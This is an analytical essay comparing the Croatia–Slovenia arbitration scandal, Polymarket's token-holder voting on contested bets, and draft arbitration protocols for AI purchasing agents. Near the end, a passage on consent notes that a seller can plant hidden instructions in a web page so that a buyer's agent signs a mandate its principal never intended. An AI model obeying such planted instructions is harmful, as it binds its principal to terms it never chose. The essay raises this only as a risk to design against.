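In 2015, newspapers published recordings of an arbitrator helping Slovenia in its border case with Croatia, so Croatia could accuse Slovenia of secret contact with a judge. Argentina made no such accusation against Chile in its six grounds for rejecting the Beagle Channel award. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, has a different weakness, because it sends contested bets to a vote and the voters may have bet on the answer.

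### A border treaty tied to EU membership

Croatia and Slovenia have disagreed about their border since both left Yugoslavia in 1991. They tried to settle it through expert groups, a joint commission and an American mediator. In 2001 their prime ministers reached a deal, but a Croatian parliamentary committee rejected it. The hardest questions were how to divide the Bay of Piran, on the Adriatic, and whether Slovenia's short coast should have a direct connection to the high seas.

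Slovenia joined the European Union in 2004, which let it hold up Croatia's application. In December 2008 it objected to seven chapters of the accession talks. With the European Commission's help, the two governments agreed in November 2009 to arbitrate. Slovenia then lifted its objections, and Croatia joined in July 2013. Unlike the 1902 treaty between Argentina and Chile, the agreement covered only one existing dispute, but both governments still had to promise in advance to obey the ruling.

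The tribunal had five arbitrators. The two countries jointly chose the president, Gilbert Guillaume, and two others, Vaughan Lowe and Bruno Simma, from a list drawn up by the European Commission. Slovenia then appointed Jernej Sekolec, and Croatia appointed Budislav Vukas. All five had to be impartial, including the two appointed by a single country, and neither government could discuss the case privately with any of them. The hearing ended in June 2014, and the tribunal later set 17 December 2015 as the date for its award.

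### The telephone calls

In April 2015 Slovenia's foreign minister said on television that he had "unofficial information" that his country would get its connection to the high seas. Croatia asked for an explanation, and Slovenia denied having any informal channel to the tribunal. On 22 July, a Croatian and a Serbian newspaper published recordings of two calls between Sekolec and Simona Drenik, one of Slovenia's two official representatives in the case. Neither paper explained who had made the recordings.

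The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Partial Award* (2016), the tribunal's ruling on the affair, quotes the calls at length. Sekolec told Drenik which way his colleagues seemed to be leaning. She suggested he raise her points with Simma over a private dinner, because Guillaume would be less suspicious if the doubts came from Simma. "Yes, I will work on Simma," Sekolec replied. Drenik also proposed copying her documents into new files on Sekolec's computer, so that he would appear as their author.

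Sekolec resigned the next day, and Drenik soon followed. Slovenia apologised and replaced Sekolec with Ronny Abraham, the president of the International Court of Justice, who stepped down from the tribunal within three days. Vukas, the Croatian appointee, resigned too. On 30 July Croatia told Slovenia that it was entitled to end the agreement and would stop applying it. Slovenia left its empty seat for Guillaume to fill. In September he appointed a Norwegian and a Swiss arbitrator, and the tribunal asked both governments whether the case could continue.

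### Whether new arbitrators could cure the breach

Croatia thought the damage was beyond repair. Sekolec had spent months talking and dining with the other arbitrators, so they might no longer know which of their ideas had come from him and which from Slovenia's government. New arbitrators couldn't remove improper material from the record. Croatia also argued that Slovenia's breach was serious enough to end the treaty, and that the tribunal had no authority to decide whether the treaty had ended.

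The two governments disagreed more about the remedy than about the facts. Slovenia admitted that the conduct was wrong but said Drenik had acted without its permission. It argued that the tribunal could check the record and correct anything improper. It also warned that if the tribunal stopped, any government that wanted to avoid an award could find a way to frustrate the arbitration.

In June 2016 the tribunal unanimously held that Slovenia was responsible for Drenik's conduct and had broken the treaty, but that the case should go on. A breach could end the treaty only if it defeated the treaty's purpose of settling the border. The tribunal found that Sekolec had submitted two documents, a note he shared with the other arbitrators and another document that went to the registry but never reached them. Both relied only on evidence already in the case. The tribunal gave both governments copies,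 promised to ignore the notes and views of the two departed arbitrators, and said it would consider everything afresh. It was also willing to consider another hearing.

Runjić (2019), in *Consequences of the Ex Parte Communications in the Arbitration*, calls the situation unprecedented, though the tribunal found a fairly close parallel in *Pey Casado v. Chile*, an investment case in which an arbitrator had passed part of a draft decision to the side that appointed him. After he resigned, that tribunal gave the other side the same draft, held a new hearing and finished the case.

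The tribunal's reasoning is quite convincing on the documents, which anyone could compare with the record, but weaker on the conversations. Guillaume, Lowe and Simma had all listened to Sekolec, and they were still a majority of the tribunal. The effect on the outcome may have been small, since Vukas had had the same opportunity to argue with them, but the people who said so were judging their own independence. *Arbitration No Matter What* (2017), a Kluwer Arbitration Blog post, accuses them of ignoring Croatia's arguments, and the *Press release on Arbitral Tribunal's decision* (2016) from Croatia's Ministry of Foreign and European Affairs called the ruling a missed opportunity to restore confidence.

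Appointing five new arbitrators would have been a better remedy, though it would have required a second full hearing. An outside judge could also have decided whether the original three should stay. But Croatia had already said that the process couldn't continue "in this or any other similar form", so perhaps nothing would have persuaded it to return.

Croatia had other reasons to leave. It had complained in June 2015 that the award might be unfavourable, and it was already in the EU, so Slovenia could no longer block its entry. Zoran Milanović, the prime minister at the time, later called the arbitration the result of Slovenian blackmail and the withdrawal one of his favourite decisions. But Croatia had agreed to the timetable for the award only two weeks before the recordings came out. It may have sincerely objected to the scandal and also found it a convenient reason to leave.

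For the time being, the tribunal's only sanction was to make Slovenia advance the extra costs of the delay, which is a weak deterrent. Suppose the seller in the road-closure dispute could raise its chance of winning $10,000 from 50% to 60% by talking privately to the arbitrator, with a 20% chance that someone finds out and undoes the advantage. The contact is worth $1,000 if it stays secret, or 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 on average. A penalty would have to exceed $800 / 0.2 = $4,000 to deter it, four times what the seller stood to gain.

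### An award that Croatia refused

The tribunal continued without Croatia and gave its award on 29 June 2017, a year and a half late. Slovenia received about three quarters of the bay and a zone of free passage to the high seas, while Croatia did better on the disputed land near the Dragonja river. In one of the recorded calls, Drenik had relayed a forecast of almost the same result, which she attributed to a lawyer for Slovenia who knew how Guillaume thought. A good lawyer might have predicted the result even if Sekolec had no influence on it, so the match isn't evidence that he changed it, but it can't have reassured anyone in Croatia who already distrusted the tribunal.

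Croatia refused to carry out the award. Slovenia took the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in January 2020 that it had no jurisdiction because the award came from a treaty outside EU law.

Croatia received its main benefit from the agreement, EU membership, four years before the award, so Slovenia had nothing left to withhold when Croatia rejected the award. Companies could avoid this problem by leaving a deposit in escrow until the loser has paid. Polymarket does something similar, since bettors hand over their money before anyone knows the answer.

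### How Polymarket decides a contested bet

Polymarket's users buy tokens that pay $1 if their answer to a question is right and nothing if it is wrong. Someone who buys 10,000 "yes" tokens at 40 cents each pays $4,000 and collects $10,000 if the answer is yes. The money sits in a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and the program pays out as soon as it has an answer. A loser therefore can't defy the ruling, but who gets paid depends on who supplies the answer.

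For bets on whether an asset's price will rise over a fixed period, the program uses an automatic price feed. For most other questions it relies on UMA, a system whose final judges are the holders of a tradable token, also called UMA. Under the rules that Polymarket published in late November 2026, a contested bet goes through these stages:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
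2. Anyone can challenge the answer within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. After a challenge, someone proposes an answer again, with another chance to challenge it.
4. If there is a second challenge, people debate the evidence in a chat room for 24 to 48 hours.
5. UMA holders vote, which takes about two days.

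The process takes four to six days. The side that wins the vote recovers its bond and takes half of the other side's. A challenger with no bet risks $750 to gain $375, so it needs a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. A challenger holding 10,000 tokens on the answer it wants would gain another $10,000, so it needs about a 7% chance to break even if it has to post only one bond. Like the card networks' fee, the bond discourages challenges over small sums but does little to discourage those over large ones.

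Since August 2025, only approved parties have been able to propose answers in markets that use a newer version of UMA's system, although Polymarket's general guide still describes proposing as open to anyone. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) put the initial list at 37 addresses. The restriction was meant to reduce careless proposals. According to *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), a single address made 45% of the 27,378 proposals studied in November 2025. The 64 challenges that month came from 39 addresses. About 99.9% of the first proposals that could be checked matched the final answer, though this doesn't show that the final answers were correct.

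### Why voters follow the majority

Voters have to deposit, or stake, UMA tokens, and their influence is proportional to their stake. Votes stay hidden for 24 hours, and voters then reveal them over the next 24. The winning answer counts as the right one. Under the launch rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a guide to the voting system, at least 5 million tokens had to vote and 65% of staked tokens had to agree, or the question moved to another round. Voters lost 0.1% of their stake for each vote they missed or got wrong, and the voters who got it right shared the lost tokens.

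Suppose a voter has staked $1 million of tokens, and 70% of all stakes end up on the winning side. Voting with the losers costs it $1,000. Voting with the winners earns it 0.1% × 30/70 of its stake, or about $429. If q is the chance that "yes" wins, its average gains are:

Voting yes: 429q − 1,000(1 − q)

Voting no: 429(1 − q) − 1,000q

Voting yes pays better whenever q is above one half. The truth matters only if it affects what the other voters do.

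UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* argues that it usually does, because people who can't see each other's votes and aren't colluding will most likely converge on the truth. This works well for a question like who won a football match, but less well for an ambiguous one, where the easiest thing to predict may be how the largest holders will vote.

The penalty is also small compared with a large bet. If the voter in this example held 100,000 "yes" tokens but expected "no" to win, voting yes would probably cost it $1,429, the $1,000 penalty plus the $429 it would have earned by voting no. It would still gain on average from voting yes if its vote had more than about a 1.4% chance of changing the result.

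UMA's main protection is supposed to be the price of its tokens. As *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains, buying enough of them to control a vote should cost more than an attacker could win. But existing large holders don't have to buy any. Suppose a group already holds $20 million of tokens, enough to control a vote, and stands to win $5 million if the wrong answer prevails. It pays no penalty because it is the majority, so it profits unless the scandal cuts the token's price by more than 25%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, points out that such a fall would also make the next attack cheaper. The survey found that 13 wallets controlled over 65% of the votes.

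### The minerals deal and the suit

In March 2025 Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. Nobody had signed anything, but the market resolved to "yes" after a vote. One of UMA's five largest stakers, using the name BornTooLate.eth, had voted yes with about 1.3 million tokens.

Many users blamed this holder for the result. But 1.3 million tokens are only about a quarter of the 5 million required for the vote, so other wallets must have supported "yes", whether or not the same person controlled them. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that anyone involved made much money from the bet. CryptoNewz (2025) reported that UMA's supporters denied it was an attack. Voters could have produced this result without a plot if they expected the others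 to choose "yes".

Polymarket accepted that the market had resolved too soon but refused refunds, because it didn't consider this a "market failure". It promised clearer rules, according to *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*.

A few months later, in a $237 million market, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He appeared in a dark jacket and matching trousers, which about a dozen news outlets called a suit. The market's rules relied on "a consensus of credible reporting", but UMA's voters settled on "no". Fewer than ten holders supplied nearly all of the roughly 18 million tokens in the vote, and three addresses supplied over 70%, according to The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket*.

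The holders of those three addresses could outvote everyone else, but this doesn't show that they were corrupt. A communications agency, apparently the designer's, said that the outfit could be called a suit, though not a traditional one. That supported "yes", as the news reports did, but left an honest voter some room to disagree. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds* reported that one successful Polymarket trader admitted to betting on how UMA would vote rather than on the facts. If enough money is bet this way, the market price stops being useful evidence of what happened.

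### Larger disputes in 2026

The Wall Street Journal examined UMA voters in May 2026 and found that at least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result (Chepkova 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). Interested voters may not have decided all of these disputes, since some may have had few tokens. But the one-in-five figure could also be too low, because it misses voters who bet through accounts that nobody can trace to them.

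Bloomberg's Nicole and Pogkas, in *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, found a similar concentration. As quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, they found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, and had almost always voted together and for the winning side. A bloc with half the votes will nearly always be on the winning side, so this record isn't evidence that the nine were accurate. They might vote together because they are colluding, reading the same chat room, or agreeing about easy questions.

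Polymarket replied that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, still called the process "messy" and promised improvements, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. The contracts that do go to a vote can be very large. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a $345 million market that, in June 2026, depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent" end to hostilities. An $85 million dispute about a bitcoin sale by the company Strategy was also waiting for a vote that month. Polymarket couldn't override the result, according to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*.

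Polymarket can still influence a vote by clarifying the question, because UMA's voters are supposed to consider its clarifications. This is awkward when the bet is about Polymarket. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that in December 2025 token holders had to decide whether a small test of Polymarket's American site counted as a launch, with $59 million bet on the answer.

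In July a lawsuit reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleged that the process is open to manipulation. Polymarket and UMA's developers had planned to improve or replace it, but by June those plans were on hold. In October Polymarket was testing a new version of its software with interchangeable ways of settling bets, according to *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* (Smith, 2026). It has also planned its own token, which might replace UMA's. A new token wouldn't help much if a few holders controlled it too. In early December 2026 another bet reached the final review after two challenges, so the old procedure was still running.

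### Testing the remedies

In the border case, a party secretly communicated with an arbitrator who was supposed to be neutral. On Polymarket, anyone with a bet can become an arbitrator by buying tokens, so a remedy for one problem may do little about the other.

Disclosure helped the border tribunal, which could show both governments exactly what Sekolec had submitted, though not what he had said at dinner. Polymarket's votes are already public once voters reveal them, which is how journalists counted them. But the blockchain records addresses rather than names. Disclosure also works only if someone can act on it, and losing bettors have no way to remove a voter whose conflict they discover.

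Selecting arbitrators at random makes it harder to plan in advance to approach one. ADRP, a draft arbitration protocol for AI agents, includes random selection. If the border tribunal had drawn its members by lot, Slovenia couldn't have chosen Sekolec, though Drenik could still have telephoned whoever was drawn. On Polymarket, a lottery that gave each wallet an equal chance would be easy to cheat, because a holder could split its tokens among thousands of wallets. Weighting the lottery by tokens would avoid this, but the largest holders would still win most of the seats. The table shows how often a bloc would get a majority on a panel of nine drawn from a large pool.

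| Bloc's share of the tokens | Chance of a majority on the panel |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% |

If all token holders voted and a simple majority decided, a bloc with 40% would lose whenever everyone else opposed it, but with random panels it would win about a quarter of the time. Random selection therefore needs a pool of arbitrators who are already independent of each other. The 6,700 insurance employees who serve Arbitration Forums are a better pool than a few large token holders.

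Replacing an arbitrator can work if someone discovers the problem before the award and the new arbitrator starts afresh. The border case took an extra year and a half even though only two of the five arbitrators were replaced. Polymarket can't replace its voters by holding a second vote, because it would go to the same token holders. It could use different judges instead. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studies language models for this purpose, though AI judges can be biased too.

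Banning people from voting on markets they have bet on would address Polymarket's problem most directly. American insurers have a similar rule, which works because Arbitration Forums knows who employs each arbitrator. Polymarket would have to know who controls each wallet, or a voter could bet from a second one or through a friend. The ban would also have to last until the vote is public. Trading continues until a market resolves, so a large holder of voting tokens could otherwise cast a hidden vote for "yes" and then buy "yes" tokens cheaply before anyone else sees the vote.

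Companies that use AI agents could enforce a ban more easily if each agent is registered to a named principal. The rule would then disqualify every agent belonging to a company with money at stake, however many agents it runs. It still wouldn't stop a company from asking a friendly supplier to vote in its favor. UMA's *Known Issues* lists voter bribery as a problem, and a bribed voter doesn't need to hold a position.

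## Arbitration protocols written for AI agents

Some developers are now writing dispute procedures specifically for AI agents. One of the most detailed, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (*ADRP*, Stone 2026), sets out who may file a dispute, who decides it, what it costs and how the money moves afterwards. It covers only American businesses whose agents trade with each other.

ADRP is one company's draft and has not been adopted as a standard. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The current version dates from September 2026 and expires in March 2027. According to its acknowledgements, the design came out of a session with a panel of nine AI agents. Two of them estimated a less than 50% chance that a typical order would contain adequate acceptance criteria.

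### A mandate signed at deployment

A company that uses ADRP signs an Arbitration Mandate when it deploys an agent. Google's mandates for agent payments record what an agent may buy, but as *Quantifying Trust* (2026) points out, they don't cover escrow or disputes. The Arbitration Mandate fills that gap by naming a list of arbitrators, a governing law and a fee schedule, and by specifying what happens if the arbitrators are late. An agent without one can make only instant purchases that allow no dispute.

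The company can replace its mandate at any time, but the new version applies only to new orders. A buyer therefore can't change the rules once it expects to lose, just as an American insurer can't escape a pending case by resigning.

The insurers all sign the same agreement, but under ADRP each company signs its own. Two companies could choose different laws, or different outcomes for a late ruling, and the draft has no rule for deciding which choice applies.

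### Why agents can't file

An agent that detects a problem can send its principal a flag, a signed note of up to one kilobyte. Only the principal, or a delegate such as its compliance team, can start a case by filing a dispute and paying the fee. For most orders of up to $1,000, the principal has 72 hours to act before the flag lapses.

Stone bases this rule on American law, under which the companies are the parties to a deal and the software only carries it out. The rule could limit frivolous claims, since an agent that flags 200 orders a day still needs someone to file 200 disputes. But a filing is a message signed with the principal's key, so a company could remove that limit by letting its software use the key.

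The draft also suggests capping each principal's disputes at 0.5% of its transactions over the past 30 days. Unless the cap rounds up, a company that had placed 100 orders in that time couldn't dispute any of them, even if a seller had sent it an empty file.

### Disputes for code and disputes for arbitrators

A secure record of an agent's actions, like a signed mandate, can't show that the agent's principal got what it wanted. In the road-closure example, the record might prove that the sales agent sent a file at 10:02, but not that the closures in it were recent enough.

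ADRP therefore uses code to decide disputes that depend only on signed records, such as whether someone altered a record, or whether an agent exceeded its mandate or had expired credentials. Arbitrators decide disputes about meaning, such as complaints about poor quality, a vague order, or goods that match the order but don't suit the buyer's purpose.

A dispute's route depends partly on how the buyer wrote the order. A program can check that every closure has a confirmation time less than 24 hours old, but it can't check that the closures are "current" without a definition. Stone requires anyone who runs ADRP to provide software that turns plain English into such tests. He warns that otherwise the procedure will cost too much for orders under $10. He also cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, where about 40% of cases depend on an ambiguous specification.

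The boundary between the two routes isn't always clear. An earlier version, *ADRP* (April 2026), assigned claims that an agent had exceeded its mandate to both routes. The September version sends them to code and forbids arbitration, but its algorithm only checks a ruling that an arbitrator has already signed. It has no step that compares a purchase with the mandate. Developers would each have to write that step, and might write it differently.

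### An $800 order from delivery to payment

Suppose the buyer in the road-closure dispute had placed a smaller order, $800 for "current closures", with the money held in escrow by a payment company. The seller delivers closures confirmed within the past week, but the buyer wanted closures from the past day.

| Stage | Time allowed | Fee the filer deposits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filing a dispute | 72 hours from delivery | $80 |
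| Ruling by a panel of AI arbitrators | 4 hours | None |
| Appeal to a larger panel | 12 hours from the ruling | $120 |

If the buyer does nothing for 72 hours, the seller gets the $800. If the buyer files a dispute, it deposits 10% of the order's value and both sides submit evidence. The AI panel can release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split it. An appeal costs one and a half times the original fee and goes to five new arbitrators, at least four of whom must agree on the final ruling.

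If the buyer files at the last moment, the loser appeals at the last moment and the second panel also takes four hours, the whole case lasts 92 hours. That is within the seven days that ADRP holds the money and far quicker than a card dispute, which can take more than six months. But the draft doesn't clearly require the money to stay in escrow until the time for an appeal has passed.

A buyer that wins gets its $80 back. If it loses, it forfeits $40 if it brought new evidence and the whole $80 if it didn't. With the whole fee at risk, a buyer gains on average from filing if its chance of winning is above

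80/(800 + 80) = 9%

For the same order, Mastercard's $500 fee would require a 38% chance of winning. ADRP's fee rises with the order's value, so the 9% threshold holds for any order from $10 to $10,000. This fee keeps small claims affordable but does little to discourage weak ones.

The seller has even less reason to concede. If it loses, it owes no filing fee, only the arbitrators' pay of $16 (2% of the order's value). Contesting a claim is worthwhile if the seller has more than about a 2% chance of keeping the $800. The draft takes this $16 from the loser's escrow, but if the seller loses, the money in escrow belongs to the buyer.

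Stone's example is a $250 hotel booking. A small business asks its agent for a room in Portland and gets one in Maine instead of Oregon, because the order didn't name the state. The AI panel returns $175 to the business and gives the hotel's side $75. The business also loses half of its $25 fee. This seems harsh on the hotel, which may have held the room as ordered. The business wrote the vague order and its agent chose the wrong city, so a stricter arbitrator might have let the hotel keep the full price.

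An award under ADRP can't exceed the price of the order. If a haulier relied on outdated closure data and lost $20,000 in late deliveries, it could recover at most the $800 price. Recovering more would require a lawsuit or a separate arbitration. But as on Polymarket, the loser can't withhold money already in escrow.

Disputes over orders above $1,000 go to human arbitrators. For the original $10,000 file, the buyer would have 14 days to open a dispute and would deposit $1,000. The arbitrators would have 24 hours to rule.

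### Late rulings and SwarmSync's list

The draft contradicts itself about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. Under its table of time limits, the buyer gets the money back, but the text below it says a missed deadline must not quietly decide the case. Each mandate has to specify an outcome, and Stone recommends keeping the money in escrow while a new panel takes over.

The contradiction seems to be an editing mistake. The April version required a refund in both places, and the September revision changed only the text. But if a developer followed the table, a buyer could file baseless disputes and profit on average whenever the arbitrators missed more than 9% of their deadlines, because the automatic refunds would exceed the fees it lost. The buyer could also file many disputes at once to make the arbitrators late.

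SwarmSync decides which people and AI models are on the list of approved arbitrators. A random draw picks the panel for each case, but if every approved arbitrator depended on SwarmSync for work, each panel would too. Stone acknowledges that one operator could dominate the list and hopes to decentralise it later. Polymarket's experience suggests that decentralising may not help if a few large holders end up with most of the votes.

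The draft is also unclear about how many arbitrators must agree. It refers to a panel of "3 of 5" but requires four of five to override the record of delivery. Each ruling has space for only one arbitrator's signature. As written, the program that checks rulings would accept a ruling signed by a single approved arbitrator, even if the rest of the panel disagreed.

Before general release, Stone requires a 90-day pilot in which the procedure would run alongside real transactions without controlling them. He would reconsider the design if code settled fewer than 60% of disputes by day 60, and seek a legal opinion if anyone challenged an Arbitration Mandate in court.

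### The Legal Context Protocol and the Agentic Dispute Protocol

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that has administered arbitrations since 1926, took on the narrower problem of proving which terms applied to a purchase. In June 2026 it launched the Legal Context Protocol with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry. The founding contributors include Google, IBM and Wayfair. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes a way to prove the terms without the two sides having to argue about whose records to believe.

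Before paying, a buyer's agent fetches the seller's terms and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. The fingerprint goes into the payment record, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can recompute the fingerprint from its copy and compare it with the one in the payment record. If both sides lose their copies, the terms can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

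If the final order in the original road-closure dispute had been among the fingerprinted terms, the companies could have proved whether it said "past day" or "past week". They might still have disagreed about whether the purchasing agent had permission to accept the change, or whether the file matched the order, and the protocol doesn't provide anyone to decide those questions.

The basic version proves even less, because Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, a preview from May 2026, requires a seller to publish only a link to its terms. The fingerprint is optional, and so is an arbitration clause. Bridget McCormack, then president of the American Arbitration Association, said in its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* that sellers could decide whether to include one. The association earns fees from arbitration, so it would benefit if many did. Agent Legal Context's *Dispute Resolution*,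 a similar specification built around Integra's records, included a full procedure with hearings and appeals.

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reported that the protocol stops high-value purchases until a person approves them, but the association says the protocol doesn't block or slow a deal. Both can be right, because the buyer can add its own rule. In one example from the Legal Context Protocol, an agent may sign commitments of up to $10,000, so a $25,000 commitment goes to a human.

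An earlier draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), lets agents do more, including file disputes, submit evidence and receive awards themselves. The companies can choose arbitration, mediation or a decision by a technical expert, and the panel can include people, AI models or both. The protocol mostly standardises the messages and keeps a tamper-evident log of the case, leaving the rules to the parties. The draft expired in April 2026.

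Kotecha calls his company, Consulate, the protocol's "first production deployment", but the draft reports no real cases. Its sample listing for an AI arbitrator shows 15,420 completed cases, but only to illustrate the format.

There is better evidence that agents use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of agents on blockchains, examined payments through the Agent Commerce Protocol, which settles every job through a single shared escrow contract. The contract pays the seller after deducting fees for the platform and for an evaluator who judges the work.

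### Whether an agent can bind its principal to arbitrate

For more than 25 years, American law has allowed software to form contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person to be bound.

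The Federal Arbitration Act requires a written agreement to arbitrate but not a handwritten signature. An electronic clause should therefore meet the writing requirement if the parties accepted it. A court can still refuse to enforce the clause for reasons that would invalidate any contract, such as fraud.

The safest method is for a human with authority to sign the arbitration agreement before the agent starts work. The agent then only has to identify which deals the agreement covers. ADRP's mandate works roughly like this, but a company's signed policy doesn't become an agreement until another company accepts compatible terms. Stone tells companies to get legal advice and forbids them to claim that using ADRP guarantees enforcement.

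Letting the agent accept an arbitration clause during a purchase is riskier. Suppose the seller's terms include a clause and the buyer never told its agent whether it was allowed to accept one. The seller would argue that the agent was the buyer's tool and that the buyer is responsible for what it accepted. The buyer would have a better defence if the seller had seen a mandate that ruled out arbitration.

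Courts normally decide whether the companies formed an agreement. If the companies did, and one of them claims that fraud induced the whole contract, the arbitrator usually decides that claim. A buyer that wants to stay in court therefore has a reason to argue that its agent never had authority, rather than that the seller deceived it.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law body, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, under which a contract isn't invalid just because automated systems made it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, a system's actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, so it doesn't by itself settle these questions for deals between countries.

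The New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries to recognise written arbitration agreements and enforce foreign awards, with limited exceptions. Its definition of a written agreement lists signed documents and exchanges of letters or telegrams. UNCITRAL recommended in 2006 that courts not treat this list as complete, which should make it easier to rely on agreements between software agents.

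A court can refuse to enforce an award if the arbitration agreement was invalid, or if the loser had no proper notice or chance to present its case. Very fast procedures could give the loser grounds to claim the latter. Suppose an arbitration service notifies only the losing company's agent, and a panel rules four hours later, while it is the middle of the night at the company. The company could argue that it never had a real opportunity to respond. Also notifying a named person would weaken that argument, though it might slow the case down.

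### Consent by mistake or manipulation

An agent can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. In an example McCormack gave, a configuration error causes a manufacturer's purchasing agent to accept a clause that makes the manufacturer pay for claims against its suppliers, including claims that the suppliers caused. The agent makes 12,000 purchases on these terms over one weekend. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual.

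McCormack suggests that the manufacturer would by then have ratified most of the deals. Someone who accepts the benefits of an unauthorised deal ratifies it and becomes bound by it. But ratification normally requires knowledge of the important facts, and no employee had read the clause, so the manufacturer could reasonably disagree. A court would have to decide whether information that only the software had processed counts as the company's knowledge.

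The same mistake could commit a company to arbitration under rules its opponent chose. A rule requiring human approval for purchases above $10,000 wouldn't catch it if an agent made 12,000 purchases of $800 each, which would total $9.6 million. Limiting how many times an agent can accept an unfamiliar clause would work better, because someone would see the clause after the first few purchases.

A seller can also manipulate an agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The agent might then sign a mandate its principal never intended. Stone calls such mandates "hallucinated" and says ADRP hasn't solved the problem for smaller orders.

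Under the 2024 model law, a seller can't rely on an action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. This rule would cover a seller that planted the hidden instructions. It would be harder to apply if a third party had planted them and the seller saw only an ordinary order.

A company that didn't consent to arbitration needs a way out of it, but a company that expects to lose could misuse that exit. Under ADRP, a case stops if someone disputes the validity of the mandates, and another forum has to resolve that question. A seller that wanted to delay an $800 refund could challenge the mandate and leave the money frozen. The buyer might then settle for less to avoid a lawsuit.

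ADRP has a similar weakness. If a company loses its legal capacity during a case, for instance by dissolving, or if its proof of capacity expires, the case stops and the buyer gets a refund. As written, a buyer about to lose could let its own proof expire and get its money back. A better rule would keep the money in escrow, at least when the buyer caused the problem.

### Agents that return under a new name

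Expelling a seller may achieve little if it can return under a new identity. A company like the American insurer with five disputes a year would lose $67,500 in future savings if a scheme expelled it. But if it could rejoin under another name for $500, expulsion would cost it only $500, and it would have little reason to pay a $5,000 award unless courts or an escrow enforced it.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents issue their own identities when they start up, without government approval. Each agent would then build a reputation that it could lose by cheating. The paper also proposes attaching lasting records of misconduct to an identity, but these records don't help if the agent can start again under a new identity.

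Reputation can still discourage cheating if newcomers find it hard to get work. A seller with a good record might earn $2,000 a month more than a new one. If it takes six months to rebuild that record, changing its name costs the seller about $12,000, so it would do better to pay the $5,000 award. But honest newcomers also earn less for six months. A returnable deposit would have a similar effect without requiring buyers to distrust everyone new, although small companies might struggle to afford it.

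It makes more sense to attach a reputation record to the principal than to the agent. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) describes a payment system that registers each agent's owner and fingerprints features of the agent such as its instructions and tool settings. The fingerprint can reveal tampering, but it changes whenever the owner makes a routine update, so it can't be used to carry a reputation from one version to the next.

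Tracking the principal only partly solves the problem, since its owners can close one company and open another. American insurers can't easily do this because each state licenses them. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that standards bodies still need to fill.

Delaware is considering a new type of corporate entity for autonomous agents, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026). Public registration could make an agent easier to trace. But if each agent could have its own company with almost no assets, a principal might abandon the company whenever it lost a case. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would reduce that risk.

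### Escrow and clearing instead of arbitration

Some designers would rather avoid arbitration. Xu proposes that a program hold the buyer's money and release it when the seller proves it has done the work. The program would serve as the contract, the escrow and the court. In Goenka and colleagues' version, the agent doing the work must produce evidence, such as a signed record from secure hardware, that passes tests both sides agreed on beforehand.

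The case for this is strong when a program can test the result. The seller doesn't have to trust the buyer to pay, and neither side needs to care about future business. The decision takes seconds and costs almost nothing. An agent that pays a tenth of a cent for a calculation couldn't sensibly use ADRP, whose minimum filing fee of $1 is a thousand times the payment.

But someone still has to decide whether the seller has met the condition. In the *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026), the seller's ordering or booking system determines whether the seller delivered and how much it must refund, and an independent arbiter is optional. Relying on the seller's system may be convenient for a hotel cancellation, where the rules are simple, but it would be a poor way to judge the road-closure file because the seller would in effect be ruling on its own work.

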